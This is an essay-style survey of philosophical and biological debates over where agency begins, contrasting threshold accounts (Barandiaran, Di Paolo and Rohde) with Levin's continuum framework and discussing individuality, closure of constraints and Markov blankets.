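# Threshold accounts of minimal agency and their dispute with continuum accounts

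## The question of where agency begins

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. In everyday speech, people and dogs are agents and puddles are not. Theories of minimal agency concern how little a system can be or do and still count as an agent. Philosophers have mostly used human intentional action as their model of agency, and Pacherie observes in *Agency* (2026) that this starting point makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler. Philosophers of biology have started with simpler systems instead. According to Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the view that organisms as such are agents is now a central topic in their field.

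Threshold accounts hold that a system must meet stated conditions to count as an agent at all, though agents may then differ in degree. Pure continuum accounts hold instead that agency varies by degree, with no lower bound separating agents from non-agents. Threshold theorists worry mainly about overattribution, calling something an agent when it is not one. Setting the threshold too high produces the opposite error, underattribution.

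### Four cases and the definitions that fail to settle them

Hardly anyone would call a falling stone an agent, but many biologists would call a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient one. Opinions divide over a thermostat that switches on a heater when the room cools, and over a small wheeled robot that drives around an arena and turns when its sensors detect a wall.

Sophistication of behaviour cannot sort these cases, because a robot with a ring of distance sensors may well have richer behaviour than the bacterium. The bacterium cannot steer towards the sugar. It swims roughly straight, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. Because it tumbles less often while the sugar concentration around it is rising, it drifts towards higher concentrations over time. In *Defining Agency*, the 2009 paper that gave the threshold view its best-known form, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde point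 out that the bacterium has no access to its own movement through space and senses only a single intensity going up or down.

An agent may be anything we predict better by assuming it has goals. This test looks more promising, but a thermostat passes it easily ("it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees"), and it concerns the predictor's convenience. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (2023), the science writer Philip Ball gives a version of the stone case in which someone drops a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws give the cannonball's whole path. The pigeon breaks no physical law either, but predicting where it goes requires assuming that it has goals, such as not hitting the ground. Ball notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who made this way of predicting famous, left open whether the goals are really there.

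The standard textbook definition in artificial intelligence is deliberately loose in a similar way. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. The words "can be viewed" make the definition broad, since an observer could view even the stone as sensing gravity and acting on the air. Russell and Norvig's own example is a pocket calculator, which one could describe as choosing to display "4" after the keystrokes "2 + 2 =", although the description would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They state explicitly that the notion is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. That is reasonable for designing software, but they did not intend the definition to settle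 whether the bacterium is an agent.

Franklin and Graesser (1996) tried to tighten Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, they reviewed about ten definitions then in circulation and argued that Russell and Norvig's makes every program an agent if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. Their replacement requires a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and thereby affects what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then sits idle until called again. A wheeled robot and a bacterium pass, as does a thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser concede. The word "own" excludes very little because they count an agenda as a system's own even when another agent designed it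 in.

Barandiaran and colleagues criticise the definitions of agency from the 1990s for relying on terms that are themselves in dispute. Under one definition, an agent is a system that tries to fulfil goals, and under another, it is a system that pursues them by its own actions. We cannot tell whether a given device meets either definition until someone has explained "trying", "goal" or "action".

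The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman identified what seems to be missing. Kauffman (2003) begins with the bacterium in its glucose gradient, which we would all describe as going to get food, and calls any system that can act "on its own behalf" in an environment an "autonomous agent". By contrast, the IBM white paper in Franklin and Graesser's survey describes an intelligent agent as software that works on behalf of a user. A thermostat, insofar as it works for anyone, works on behalf of the household. Kauffman's phrase therefore separates the bacterium from the stone, the thermostat and the robot, a division many people will find right.

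In *What Is Your Question?*, Kauffman (2002) asked how a bacterium can act on its own behalf when it is just a physical system and physics contains only happenings, no doings. His tentative answer was that an agent must be able to replicate and to perform a thermodynamic work cycle, a process that does work and returns to its starting state. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, he counts all free-living organisms as agents. The two requirements pick out living cells fairly well, but neither explains why a cell can act on its own behalf. A petrol engine performs work cycles without doing so, and a mule gets food for itself although it will never reproduce. One could reply that the mule's cells replicate, but that only moves the question to the cells. Threshold theorists kept Kauffman's phrase "on its own behalf" and looked for a better account of what makes it true of a system.

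### Degrees, blurred boundaries and no boundary

People debating minimal agency often conflate three logically separate claims: that agency comes in degrees, that the boundary between having no agency and having some is vague, and that there is no such boundary.

Agency has degrees if *a(x)* takes different values among the systems that have any agency. A dog, for example, may have more than a bacterium. This is compatible with a sharp threshold, just as a pregnancy can be more or less advanced even though a person is either pregnant or not.

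Calling the lower boundary blurred means that, for some systems, nothing settles whether *a(x)* is zero or slightly above zero. Similarly, midnight is not day, even though there is no exact moment at which day ends.

The claim that agency has no lower boundary means that *a(x)* never falls to zero, however simple *x* is, or at least that nothing about *x* itself marks where it does. Temperature is comparable, since every object has some. Only an account that makes this claim is a pure continuum account, and the biologist Michael Levin's framework is the best-known example.

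A blurred boundary still has clear cases on either side, so accepting one means rejecting a pure continuum. Much of what sounds like a continuum account is compatible with a threshold. Ball suggests that agency may be a matter of degree that extends to the simplest forms of life, but perhaps no further, which is a threshold view that allows degrees of agency above the threshold. Franklin and Graesser's remark that real-world concepts have fuzzy edges implies only that the boundary is blurred.

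Threshold theorists accept that agency comes in degrees and that its boundary is blurred. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) separates patterns that follow from general physical laws, such as crystals, from organised wholes maintained by their differentiated parts, such as cells. He places agency with the latter but says the distinction is "not sharp or binary". Supercell thunderstorms and reaction-diffusion spots, which are self-sustaining blobs of chemical concentration, fall in between. They have distinguishable parts and something like individual histories, but they are short-lived and adapt very little. He also attributes a rudimentary self to a tornado but declines to call it a full-fledged agent. Borderline cases, or the observation that dogs do more than bacteria, therefore cannot alone refute the threshold view. A continuum theorist must also argue that a blurred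 boundary is no boundary at all, or that every candidate boundary reflects only our interests.

### The vocabulary of self-maintenance

Most threshold accounts come from one tradition in theoretical biology and cognitive science, called the "enactive" or "autonomy" tradition. Several of its terms mean something different elsewhere. A living cell can illustrate all of these terms.

Autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making, is the organisation of a system that continually produces the parts and the boundary of which it consists. A cell's metabolism makes the molecules that form its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's ingredients close enough together to go on reacting. Barandiaran gives a minimal scheme for a protocell, a simple precursor of living cells:

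A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

Here F is food from outside, W is waste and M is a membrane molecule. Adding the three lines cancels B and C and leaves A + F → 2A + W + M. Each turn of the cycle uses up one unit of food and yields a piece of the container and an extra A, which can start another turn.

Viability conditions are the internal and external conditions under which such a system can continue to exist. In the scheme, the membrane has to admit F slowly enough that the protocell does not burst, but fast enough to keep the reactions going. M has to form at least as fast as old membrane decays. For an actual bacterium, the conditions would also include the range of tolerable temperature and salinity.

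Autonomy generalises the idea beyond chemistry. It is the organisation of a network of processes that sustain one another and would each run down alone. Barandiaran and colleagues specify that every process in the network depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. The cell's reactions are the standard example, but the definition does not mention molecules, and Barandiaran and colleagues also apply it to patterns of nerve activity and to habits.

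Engineers use "autonomy" differently, calling a machine autonomous if it works without supervision. On Russell and Norvig's more exact definition, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear therefore has more autonomy than one that does not. Such a machine could clean a house for years without help and have no autonomy in the biological sense, because its cleaning does nothing to produce or repair its motor, and the motor would not decay any faster if the cleaning stopped. The biological sense does not require independence from the surroundings. A bacterium in a laboratory dish depends entirely on the technician who feeds it, but it is still autonomous because its processes sustain one another.

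Precariousness is the condition of processes that stop unless the network they belong to keeps them going. Cut off from the rest of the cell, the reactions that build the membrane run out of material and cease. A stone has nothing comparable to lose. Nor does a robot in its usual form: switched off and left in a cupboard, it is still the same robot a year later, whereas a cell whose metabolism fails soon comes apart. (Dormant spores are an awkward exception.)

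Coupling is the two-way influence between a system and its environment. A cell takes up glucose and releases waste, and this changes the surrounding fluid, which in turn affects what the cell can take up. Coupling alone does not rule anything out as an agent, since even a falling stone pushes the air aside and is slowed by it. Anyone who uses coupling to define agency therefore has to explain what an agent does with its coupling that a stone does not.

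### From Kant to the three conditions

Its proponents trace the tradition to Immanuel Kant, who argued in the *Critique of Judgment* that the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another, unlike the wheels of a watch. In the 1960s the philosopher Hans Jonas based the argument on metabolism. A cell constantly replaces its matter, so its identity cannot consist in that matter. Its organisation lasts, but only because the organism keeps doing something. Jonas wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea a technical form in the early 1970s with the concept of autopoiesis, and published a model of it with Ricardo Uribe in 1974. Other models of minimal living organisation, including Kauffman's, date from the same period.

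Barandiaran and colleagues credit two papers from 2000 with tracing agency to the same organisation that these theories had used to explain life. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno held that the simplest agents are chemical systems that actively constrain their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves, for instance by pumping ions across a membrane against the gradient. Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker described agents as entities whose goal-directed interactions with the environment are subject to norms.

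In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production is not enough, because a system can produce itself and still drift passively towards its own destruction. He therefore added the requirement of adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is heading out of its viability conditions and to change its states or interactions in response. On his account, an action begins when the system senses a negative tendency and ends when the response has reversed that tendency and switches off.

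Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde combined these ideas in 2009. They started from a description they expected nobody to dispute, "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" within an environment, and derived three conditions from it. The individuality condition requires the system, not an observer, to define the boundary between itself and its environment. Interactional asymmetry requires the system to modulate its coupling with the environment in a way the environment typically does not. The normativity condition requires the system to regulate the interaction according to standards of success and failure that arise from the system itself.

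They hold that each condition is necessary and that the three together are sufficient. The bacterium meets them all. The stone fails because physical forces hold it together and nothing it does keeps it in existence. The thermostat and the wheeled robot, as ordinarily built, fail the normativity condition because their goals come only from a designer. On this account, living organisation is the clearest example of what agency requires, but an artefact with the right kind of self-sustaining organisation might also meet the conditions without a metabolism.

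## Agency as a continuum with no lower bound

A pure continuum account sets no condition for agency that the bacterium meets and the thermostat fails. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (TAME), Levin (2022) puts both on a single scale with clocks, dogs, people and their tissues. Levin, who studies how cells build and repair bodies, thinks biologists' reluctance to speak of goals in anything without a brain seriously hinders their work, especially in regenerative medicine.

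### Selves and their goals

Levin calls an agent a "Self" and defines it mainly by its ability to pursue goals. A Self also has its own memories and is what rewards and punishments act on. All of this must occur at a larger scale than any of its parts could manage. When a rat learns to press a lever for food, cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut absorb the sugar. No single cell goes through both events, so the memory that links them belongs to the rat.

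Levin uses "goal" as it is used in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A system has a goal if it measures some state, stores a target value (a "setpoint") and uses energy to reduce the difference between the two. Such a system can reach the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. The cells of a salamander's leg fit this description because, wherever the leg is cut, they grow what is missing and stop when the leg is complete. A thermostat, with its temperature sensor, dial and switch, fits it too. Levin therefore proposes the simple homeostatic circuit, a device that holds some quantity near a setpoint, as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity.

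Agents differ in the size of the goals they can pursue. Levin pictures this as a "cognitive light cone", the region of space and time that contains everything an agent can work towards. A microbe's cone covers the chemical gradient around it and the next few moments. A rat can plan a little, but it cannot work towards something two months away in the next town. People can devote their lives to the state of the planet after their deaths. Seeing a distant star does not enlarge an agent's cone, because the cone covers goals and not perception.

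Levin says there is "no bright line" between cognition and physics, because evolution and bioengineering can produce intermediate forms between any two systems. He moves freely between "cognition", "agency" and "Self", and means the claim to cover all three. He also says that a kind of minimal goal-directedness runs through all of physics, so the first feedback loop is not a lower bound, though the hydrogen-atom comparison might seem to make it one.

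Levin does not say that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because basic thermodynamics already explains what the flask does, and a theory of flask cognition would not help anyone build a better flask. He therefore stops attributing agency where doing so is no longer useful. He names no condition that the flask itself fails to meet, which is why TAME counts as a pure continuum account.

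### The axis of persuadability

Levin places a system on the scale by asking what it takes to change its behaviour. He arranges the answers along an "axis of persuadability" and describes four points on it.

A mechanical clock is at the far left of the continuum. No signal, reward or argument will change how it runs, so anyone who wants to change it has to alter the mechanism, which requires detailed knowledge of how the clock works.

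The homeostatic circuit comes next. To warm a room with a thermostat, a householder needs to know where the setpoint is and how to change it, but not how the boiler produces heat. Levin suspects that living tissue is similar, and that patterns of voltage across groups of cells store something like a setpoint for anatomy. If so, an experimenter could rewrite the pattern and leave the cells to build the new shape.

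An animal that can learn sits further right on the continuum because it changes its own goals in response to experience. Levin's example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Someone working from the bottom up would have to read the visual signals from individual neurons, classify the videos, and then drive other neurons to make the bird walk to a button and peck it. A trainer just rewards the right pecks, and has to know what a pigeon finds rewarding but not how its brain turns rewards into new behaviour.

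At the far right are human beings, whose plans and values can change because someone gave them a good reason. Levin spells out what an intervener must know only for the clock, the circuit and the animal, but the pattern extends easily to humans. You can persuade a friend to change careers without knowing any neuroscience, but you need to know a fair amount about what your friend believes and cares about, and a clock requires no knowledge of that sort. Moving right along the axis therefore reduces how much the intervener must know about the mechanism, though not necessarily how much they must know in total.

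Levin insists that philosophers cannot settle a system's position by definition. Researchers have to try different approaches and see which one pays best, where

payoff = prediction and control gained ÷ effort and knowledge put in.

He gives no units for either quantity, so for now the ratio is a way of comparing approaches and not a measurement.

Levin's example of a system that biologists may have put in the wrong place on the continuum is the gene regulatory network, a set of genes that switch one another on and off. Biologists usually assume that changing such a network's behaviour means rewiring it, by adding or removing genes or altering the DNA that controls them. Levin suggests trying to train it with combinations of stimuli instead. He cites analyses that found associative learning in model networks, the kind by which a dog learns to respond to a bell that regularly precedes food.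 If networks in the body learn the same way, doctors might be able to time doses of a drug so that patients do not become habituated to it.

Learning in gene networks is the best argument for TAME, since a biologist who had ruled it out in advance would never have looked for it. But it does not show that agency has no lower bound, because a threshold theorist can accept that gene networks learn and still deny that they are agents. Levin also says that researchers can pursue his biological hypotheses without accepting TAME's "minds everywhere" commitments.

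### The debt to Dennett

Levin describes his method as a variant of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which means predicting from physical laws and the state of the thing's parts, and the design stance, which means predicting from what the thing is built to do. Anyone who plays chess against a computer takes the intentional stance. Working through the program's code would take far too long, so the player assumes that the program is trying to win and asks which move would be best.

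In TAME, Levin departs from this by asking how to change what a system does as well as how to predict it. He also adds methods, such as resetting and training, for systems between mechanisms and rational agents.

According to the blog post *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), the core thesis of Levin and Dennett's 2020 Aeon essay was that organisms, down to the single cell, are agents with agendas of their own, though not necessarily conscious ones. Most threshold theorists would agree with that much, since they also count bacteria as agents, but they disagree with Levin about whether a thermostat is an agent.

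### The overattribution charge

The case against TAME can be set out as a short argument:

1. A system has whatever degree of agency it is most useful to attribute to it for the purposes of prediction and control.
2. It is more useful to treat a thermostat as having a temperature goal than to treat it as a mere collection of parts.
3. So a thermostat has a little agency.
4. But a thermostat does not act on its own behalf, and nothing is an agent unless it does.
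5. So usefulness for prediction and control does not fix how much agency a system has.

Levin attributes a little agency to thermostats. *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, his March 2025 essay in Noema, advises against hiring a heating technician who doubts that thermostats have "nano-goals". In the 2022 paper he argues that true goals, whatever they are, must have evolved from primitive versions, and that a homeostatic circuit is a good candidate for one. He would therefore reject the requirement that an agent act on its own behalf, at least if a thermostat could not meet it. An argument for the requirement that assumes thermostats are not agents will not persuade anyone who already accepts that they are.

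One can, though, grant Levin his minimal goals and still reject the conclusion that agency has no lower bound. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) treats a goal-directed system as a small entity moving within a larger field that directs it, as sunlight directs a sunflower. A rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed by this standard. But the chapter counts only some goal-directed systems as agents, and the rock is not one of them. If that is right, agency could have a lower bound even if goal-directedness does not.

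Another part of the charge is that the result of Levin's ratio depends on who is intervening, because the effort and knowledge it counts are the intervener's. A householder does best to treat the thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, but an engineer with the circuit diagram and a faulty unit on the bench may do better to treat it as a set of parts. Likewise, if someone invented a perfect simulation of bacterial chemistry that took little effort to run, the most efficient way of predicting a bacterium might change without any change in the bacterium.

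Levin calls estimates of agency "observer-dependent" and says that estimates of intelligence reveal as much about the observer's limitations as about the system. For Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, this observer-dependence is a reason to seek a different account, because they wanted the system's own organisation to determine whether it is an agent.

### Levin's safeguard and its limits

Levin says that the scientist's task is to find the optimal position for a given system, and that it can be placed too far in either direction. Placing a system too far left means giving up an easy method for a hopeless one, like an experimenter who tries to control a pigeon neuron by neuron. If it is placed too far right, the scientist ends up attributing hopes and dreams to thermostats, which doesn't help to predict or control them. Praising a thermostat every time the room reached 20 degrees, or explaining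 to it why heating bills matter, would not change its behavior, so by Levin's own standard it is a mistake to treat a thermostat as trainable or open to reason.

This constraint answers the cruder complaint that TAME lets people attribute any mental state they like to anything. But it only limits how much agency a thermostat can have, and threshold theorists object to its having any. Praising a thermostat or arguing with it does not change its behavior, but turning the dial does, so the test that rules out attributing hopes and dreams to it also confirms that it has a nano-goal.

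The test also cannot show whether a goal belongs to the system itself or to someone using it. A laboratory technician can steer bacteria by moving the sugar, much as a householder controls a heating system by turning the dial. For a threshold theorist, the important difference is that a bacterium dies if it stops finding food, whereas nothing happens to a thermostat in a cold room. This difference changes Levin's ratio only if it affects how well someone can predict or control the system.

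He does argue that a system's origin and material do not reliably indicate its agency, and that engineers might build minds as well as evolution has. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only evolved, living things can be agents, but it does not address the enactive conditions, which concern how a system is organised now.

It is also unclear what baseline Levin should use to judge whether attributing a goal improves prediction. He dismisses the thermos because no account of its cognition improves on thermodynamics. But someone digging a drainage ditch who knows no fluid mechanics can predict the water's path very well, and with little effort, by thinking that water "wants" to go downhill. Levin could reply that the comparison should be with the best available physics, so the digger's ignorance doesn't count. But then it is hard to see why the householder's ignorance of circuits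 should count in favour of the thermostat's goal. Or he could accept that water has a trace of goal-directedness, which would fit his remark about physics but make his refusal to credit the thermos with any look like a matter of convenience.

### Jaeger's critique and Levin's later statements

The systems biologist Johannes Jaeger defends nearly the opposite position. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he compares living systems with algorithms and concludes that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so. He argues that living systems manufacture themselves and can therefore have goals of their own, while an algorithm gets its target from outside. According to The Transmitter's *Johannes Jaeger explains why we should care*, he still holds that living things must continually regenerate themselves and judge what matters for staying alive, and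 that AI does neither.

In 2024 Jaeger attacked Levin in a blog post titled "Why TAME is lame". Readers disagree about its main point. The philosopher Matthew Segall, in *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024), takes the basic criticism to be that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and evolution. Whether or not he does, this has little bearing on where agency begins, because a tissue could store its target shape in chemical gradients instead of voltages and still be a homeostatic system.

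Jaeger makes a more relevant objection, according to a contributor's paraphrase in the forum thread *Where Does the Mind Start. Michael Levin offers some clarity*. He accuses Levin of making bold claims about minds in cells and then, when pressed, falling back on ordinary talk of control loops and computation. The framework would then add only a new name for mechanisms biologists already recognised.

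The accusation of concealment seems unfair, because the 2022 paper states openly that it uses "goals" in the cybernetic sense. The new name has also been of some use if it led researchers to look for learning in gene networks. But the objection does show that Levin's claim is ambiguous. He could mean that a thermostat has a small amount of the agency that people have, or only that it is sometimes helpful to talk as if it did. Showing that such talk is useful is not enough to establish the first reading, and the second is compatible with a threshold, since it can be helpful to talk as if something were an agent when it is not one.

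Segall defends Levin by reading him modestly. He thinks Levin entertains panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, only as a tool for generating predictions, and he denies that Levin's laboratory work presupposes any particular metaphysics. Segall himself prefers the bolder claim, taken from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, that some degree of agency operates at every scale from quantum events to conscious decisions. He does not think matter wholly without agency could give rise to it. This is a pure continuum account in which agency does not depend on observers, but it gives up the experimental test that makes Levin's version attractive to scientists.

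Levin's Noema essay leans towards the modest reading. He treats both mental and mechanical terms as proposed "protocols" for interacting with a system, not as claims about what it is. On this view, an orthopaedic surgeon should treat a patient's body as a machine and a psychoanalyst should not, and neither has the one correct description. If he means this strictly, then the thermostat's nano-goal is just a tool for the technician, and Levin does not disagree with a threshold theorist about what the thermostat is. Yet he also complains that people underrate simple systems, which sounds like a claim about the systems themselves.

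The essay does not mention Jaeger, but much of it addresses critics who share his outlook. Levin counts himself in the same organicist tradition as Maturana and Varela, and asks its members to apply their own insight more widely. They say that no mechanical model captures everything about a living thing. He replies that no such model captures everything about a machine either, and that even simple algorithms have unexpected competencies, so the fact that a synthetic system follows an algorithm does not settle whether it has a degree of mind. This is a fair warning against assuming that engineers fully understand what they build, but it gives no positive reason to credit a machine with agency, because a system can behave unexpectedly without having any goals, as the weather often does.

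Segall's *Goals Go All the Way Down* (2025) discusses a dialogue with the anthropologist Terrence Deacon in which a more direct challenge to the threshold view came up. In Segall's account, Levin holds that any system capable of error is already subject to norms. Threshold theorists agree that norms and the possibility of error go together, but they ask where the standard comes from. A thermostat whose broken sensor leaves the house freezing has gone wrong by the household's standard, but is itself no worse off. Deacon uses "normative chemistry" to mean chemistry in which some outcomes are better or worse for a self-organising system. Levin compares this to chemical processes that an experimenter can train with rewards and punishments, which again describes the process from the experimenter's point of view.

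Levin has also been working on a measure that might depend less on the observer. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define biological intelligence as how efficiently a system searches a space of possible solutions. This could quantify comparisons that TAME left informal. But a search is efficient only relative to a target, and the target can come from outside the system, as when a satellite navigation system searches very efficiently for a route to a destination that the driver typed in. A threshold theorist would still want to know what makes a target the system's own.

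## What makes a system an individual

A target can be a system's own only if the system is distinct from its surroundings. The individuality condition requires the system to establish that distinction itself. Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for their other two conditions, because without an individual, nothing can be the source of an interaction or succeed or fail in it.

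### Boundaries that observers draw

A table, pen, paper, computer and lamp form a single system, the "workplace", only because someone is interested in treating them as one. A gas in a container is even less of an individual. It is the same throughout, so it has no distinct parts to assign to a system or an environment, and only the container keeps it in one place.

The parts of a clock are at least physically connected, but this does not settle what belongs to the clock as a clock. Whether to include the winding key, for example, depends on what people need in order to tell the time. Gravity holds a planetary system together, but astronomers decide by convention how far out it extends. A robot has a frame that moves as one piece and a designer who knows what the whole is supposed to do, but neither is the robot's own doing. (With an AI system that has no body, it is not even obvious which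 thing to consider.)

A bacterium makes its own membrane, so the boundary between it and its surroundings does not depend on an observer. Its organisation also determines which features of those surroundings matter to it, since only some chemicals can harm or sustain it.

A stone has a boundary that no observer drew, since if you pull one side, the rest comes too. Barandiaran calls this kind of unity "cohesion", meaning that a system holds together despite internal and external fluctuations. But nothing a stone does keeps it together, so it does not meet the individuality condition, which requires a system's own activity to produce its boundary.

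Convection cells come closer to being individuals. Heating a thin layer of liquid strongly enough from below makes it circulate in a regular pattern, which carries heat upwards faster than conduction does. Nobody arranges the pattern, and the circulation helps to keep itself going. Barandiaran sees a minimal form of self-created individuality in such systems, as he does in the tornado.

### The regress argument

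Barandiaran and colleagues support the individuality condition with an argument adapted from Jonas. He observed that an artefact keeps its identity over time only because people remember it and go on treating it as the same thing. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If something does not define its own identity, an observer has to give it one.
2. An observer can do this only by already being an individual.
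3. If that observer also got its identity from an observer, there would have to be a third, and so on without end.
4. An endless series of observers would not explain anyone's identity.
5. So at least one observer has an identity that no other observer gave it.
6. So every agent defines its own identity.

Jonas described the identity in step 5 as "owned by, not loaned to its subject". He thought living things had it.

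The example of the stone already casts some doubt on the first premise. Two people can't avoid the endless series by giving each other an identity, because each would have to exist already to recognise the other. Barandiaran and colleagues still accept that agents may depend on a community to become what they are, and apply the argument only to agents that are already fully formed.

The main problem is the move from step 5 to step 6. Suppose an engineer decides that a robot's battery is part of the robot and its charging station is not. The engineer is a living individual, so the series stops after one step, and the argument doesn't rule out that the robot is an agent whose boundary was set by someone else. The argument does refute the view that *all* agents get their identity from observers, since observers are themselves agents and the view would presuppose what it is meant to explain.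 Step 6 requires the further premise that all agents get their identity in the same way, which someone who thinks robots are agents has no reason to accept.

A better argument for the condition is that if observers choose a system's boundaries, they also choose what is acting on what. If you draw the boundary around a thermostat, the thermostat acts on its environment by switching on a heater. If you draw it around the whole house, the switching is an internal event, and the house acts on its environment by leaking heat into the street. Anyone who wants facts about agency to be independent of observers therefore needs individuals that are independent of them too. This argument will not persuade Levin, who accepts that estimates of agency depend on the observer, but it explains why a threshold theorist needs the condition.

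### Networks that sustain themselves

The first clause of the 2009 definition makes the idea of a self-defined identity more precise by requiring an agent to be autonomous in the biological sense. This means that each of its processes depends on another, enables another and would run down in isolation. One process can enable another, for example, by supplying it with material or energy or by keeping it stable.

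Barandiaran and colleagues offer this as an objective way of picking out an individual from a set of processes, but taken literally it does not always pick out just one. The following example is an original analysis and does not come from their paper. Suppose there are four processes, with arrows showing which enables which, and that each process stops if it loses any of its support:

a ⇄ b → c ⇄ d

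Here *a* and *b* sustain each other, *c* and *d* sustain each other, and *b* also feeds *c*. A tree with mistletoe growing on it has roughly this structure, where *a* and *b* are the tree's roots and leaves and *c* and *d* are the mistletoe's parts.

All four processes together satisfy the literal wording, since each depends on another, enables another, and would run down alone. But *a* and *b* would continue if *c* and *d* disappeared, just as the tree would survive losing its mistletoe. The pair *a* and *b* also satisfies the wording on its own, and so does the pair *c* and *d*, which needs *b* only as a cell needs food. The clause therefore allows three individuals, one of which contains the other two, and an observer would have to choose between them.

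The solution is to require every process in the network to depend, directly or indirectly, on every other. The four processes together then don't meet the requirement, because *a* does not depend on *c* even indirectly, but each pair does. Barandiaran and colleagues may have intended this requirement. They explain that environmental processes are not part of a system because those processes do not depend on it in return, and by that reasoning *b* belongs to the environment of *c* and *d*.

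If *d* also fed *a*, all four processes would depend on one another, but *a* and *b* would still be mutually dependent as a pair. To get a single answer, we have to take the largest set of mutually dependent processes, which also means that no process can belong to two individuals at the same level of description. One extra arrow can therefore turn two individuals into one, so the number of individuals can depend on how strong a dependence has to be before it counts.

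### Sunlight and the environment

The same clause defines a system's environment as the outside processes that can affect the system and that it affects in return. This seems to exclude the sun from a photosynthetic bacterium's environment, because the bacterium depends on the sun but has no appreciable effect on it. The definition also requires that the conditions on which a system depends must themselves depend on its environment. One of those conditions for the bacterium is a supply of light, but that light comes from the sun, which the definition seems to exclude.

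The requirement would exclude very little if the relevant process were the light around the bacterium. The bacterium does affect that light by absorbing some of it, but a system has at least a tiny effect on almost anything that touches it.

It seems better not to require that the system influence its environment in return. Elsewhere in their paper, Barandiaran and colleagues describe the environment more loosely, as conditions that affect the system, and say only that the system *might* affect outside processes. On this reading, the environment is everything outside the system that can affect it, and coupling involves the part that the system also influences. A bacterium that swims towards the light changes how much light reaches it, but it cannot affect the sun.

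### Closure of constraints

Mutual dependence alone does not distinguish a cell from the water cycle. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and flows back through rivers, and each stage would eventually stop without the others. In *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, Brown and Vittadello (2024) list the water cycle, candles and tornadoes among the non-living systems whose processes form closed loops.

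In *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015), Montévil and Mossio look instead for loops among constraints. A constraint affects a process, but the process does not change the constraint's relevant features while it runs. Blood vessels, for example, carry oxygen close to every cell, which diffusion would not do in the same way, and delivering the oxygen does not change the vessels' shape. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and is unchanged at the end.

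Constraints do wear out over longer periods. A cell replaces its enzymes using ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and messenger RNA, which carries the sequence to be assembled. Both constrain the production of the enzymes, because they guide it without being used up, so the enzymes depend on them. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member and helps to produce or maintain at least one other.

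On this account the water cycle does not qualify, because clouds, rain and rivers are stages in a transformation and do not constrain one another. External conditions such as the ground and the sun shape the whole cycle. Montévil and Mossio also avoid the difficulty about sunlight. In their illustration, three of the five constraints depend on one another and form the system. A fourth helps to maintain the system, but nothing in the system maintains it, so it belongs to the environment.

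They add that a closed set must not be divisible into two closed sets, to avoid counting two systems as one. If the four processes in the earlier example were constraints, this rule would correctly separate the two pairs. But it would also separate them if *d* fed *a*, even though neither pair could then survive without the other. Brown and Vittadello's version is stricter and requires that no smaller part of the network be closed. They prove that only a single loop can meet this requirement, so a cell with many interlocking loops does not meet it as a whole.

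Montévil and Mossio recognise that organisms contain many overlapping loops, because so much depends on parts such as the membrane. To draw boundaries in practice, they recommend attributing closure to the largest known system of mutually dependent constraints. That works well for a single cell, but two organisms in a close symbiosis would count as one system, and ecosystems raise the same problem on a larger scale. To distinguish the partners, Montévil and Mossio propose counting the dependencies inside an expanding volume of space. The count should rise quickly until the volume contains all of the first organism, level off, and rise again when the volume reaches the second. They admit that an investigator needs some idea of where the organisms are to choose a starting point.

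*Life as Plasmas* (2026) treats closure as marking the step "from a flame to a cell". Critics of the constraint account reply that a candle flame can also be closed if it is described more thoroughly. Such a description might start with the current of rising air around the flame, which draws in oxygen and stays much the same while any particular bit of oxygen passes through. The hot zone makes the wax vapour burn and stays much the same while any particular bit of wax burns. The heat maintains the current, and the current maintains the hot zone. If both count as constraints, they seem to depend on each other in the way the definition requires.

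Accepting this would mean that closure cannot distinguish cells from flames, and that whether something is an individual may depend on how finely someone describes it. It would not make the flame an agent, since *A Matter of Time* (2026) treats closure as the organisational basis for biological agency and not as agency itself.

### Statistical boundaries

Some researchers have tried to define individuals by statistical relations between variables. One proposal uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. In symbols:

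p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

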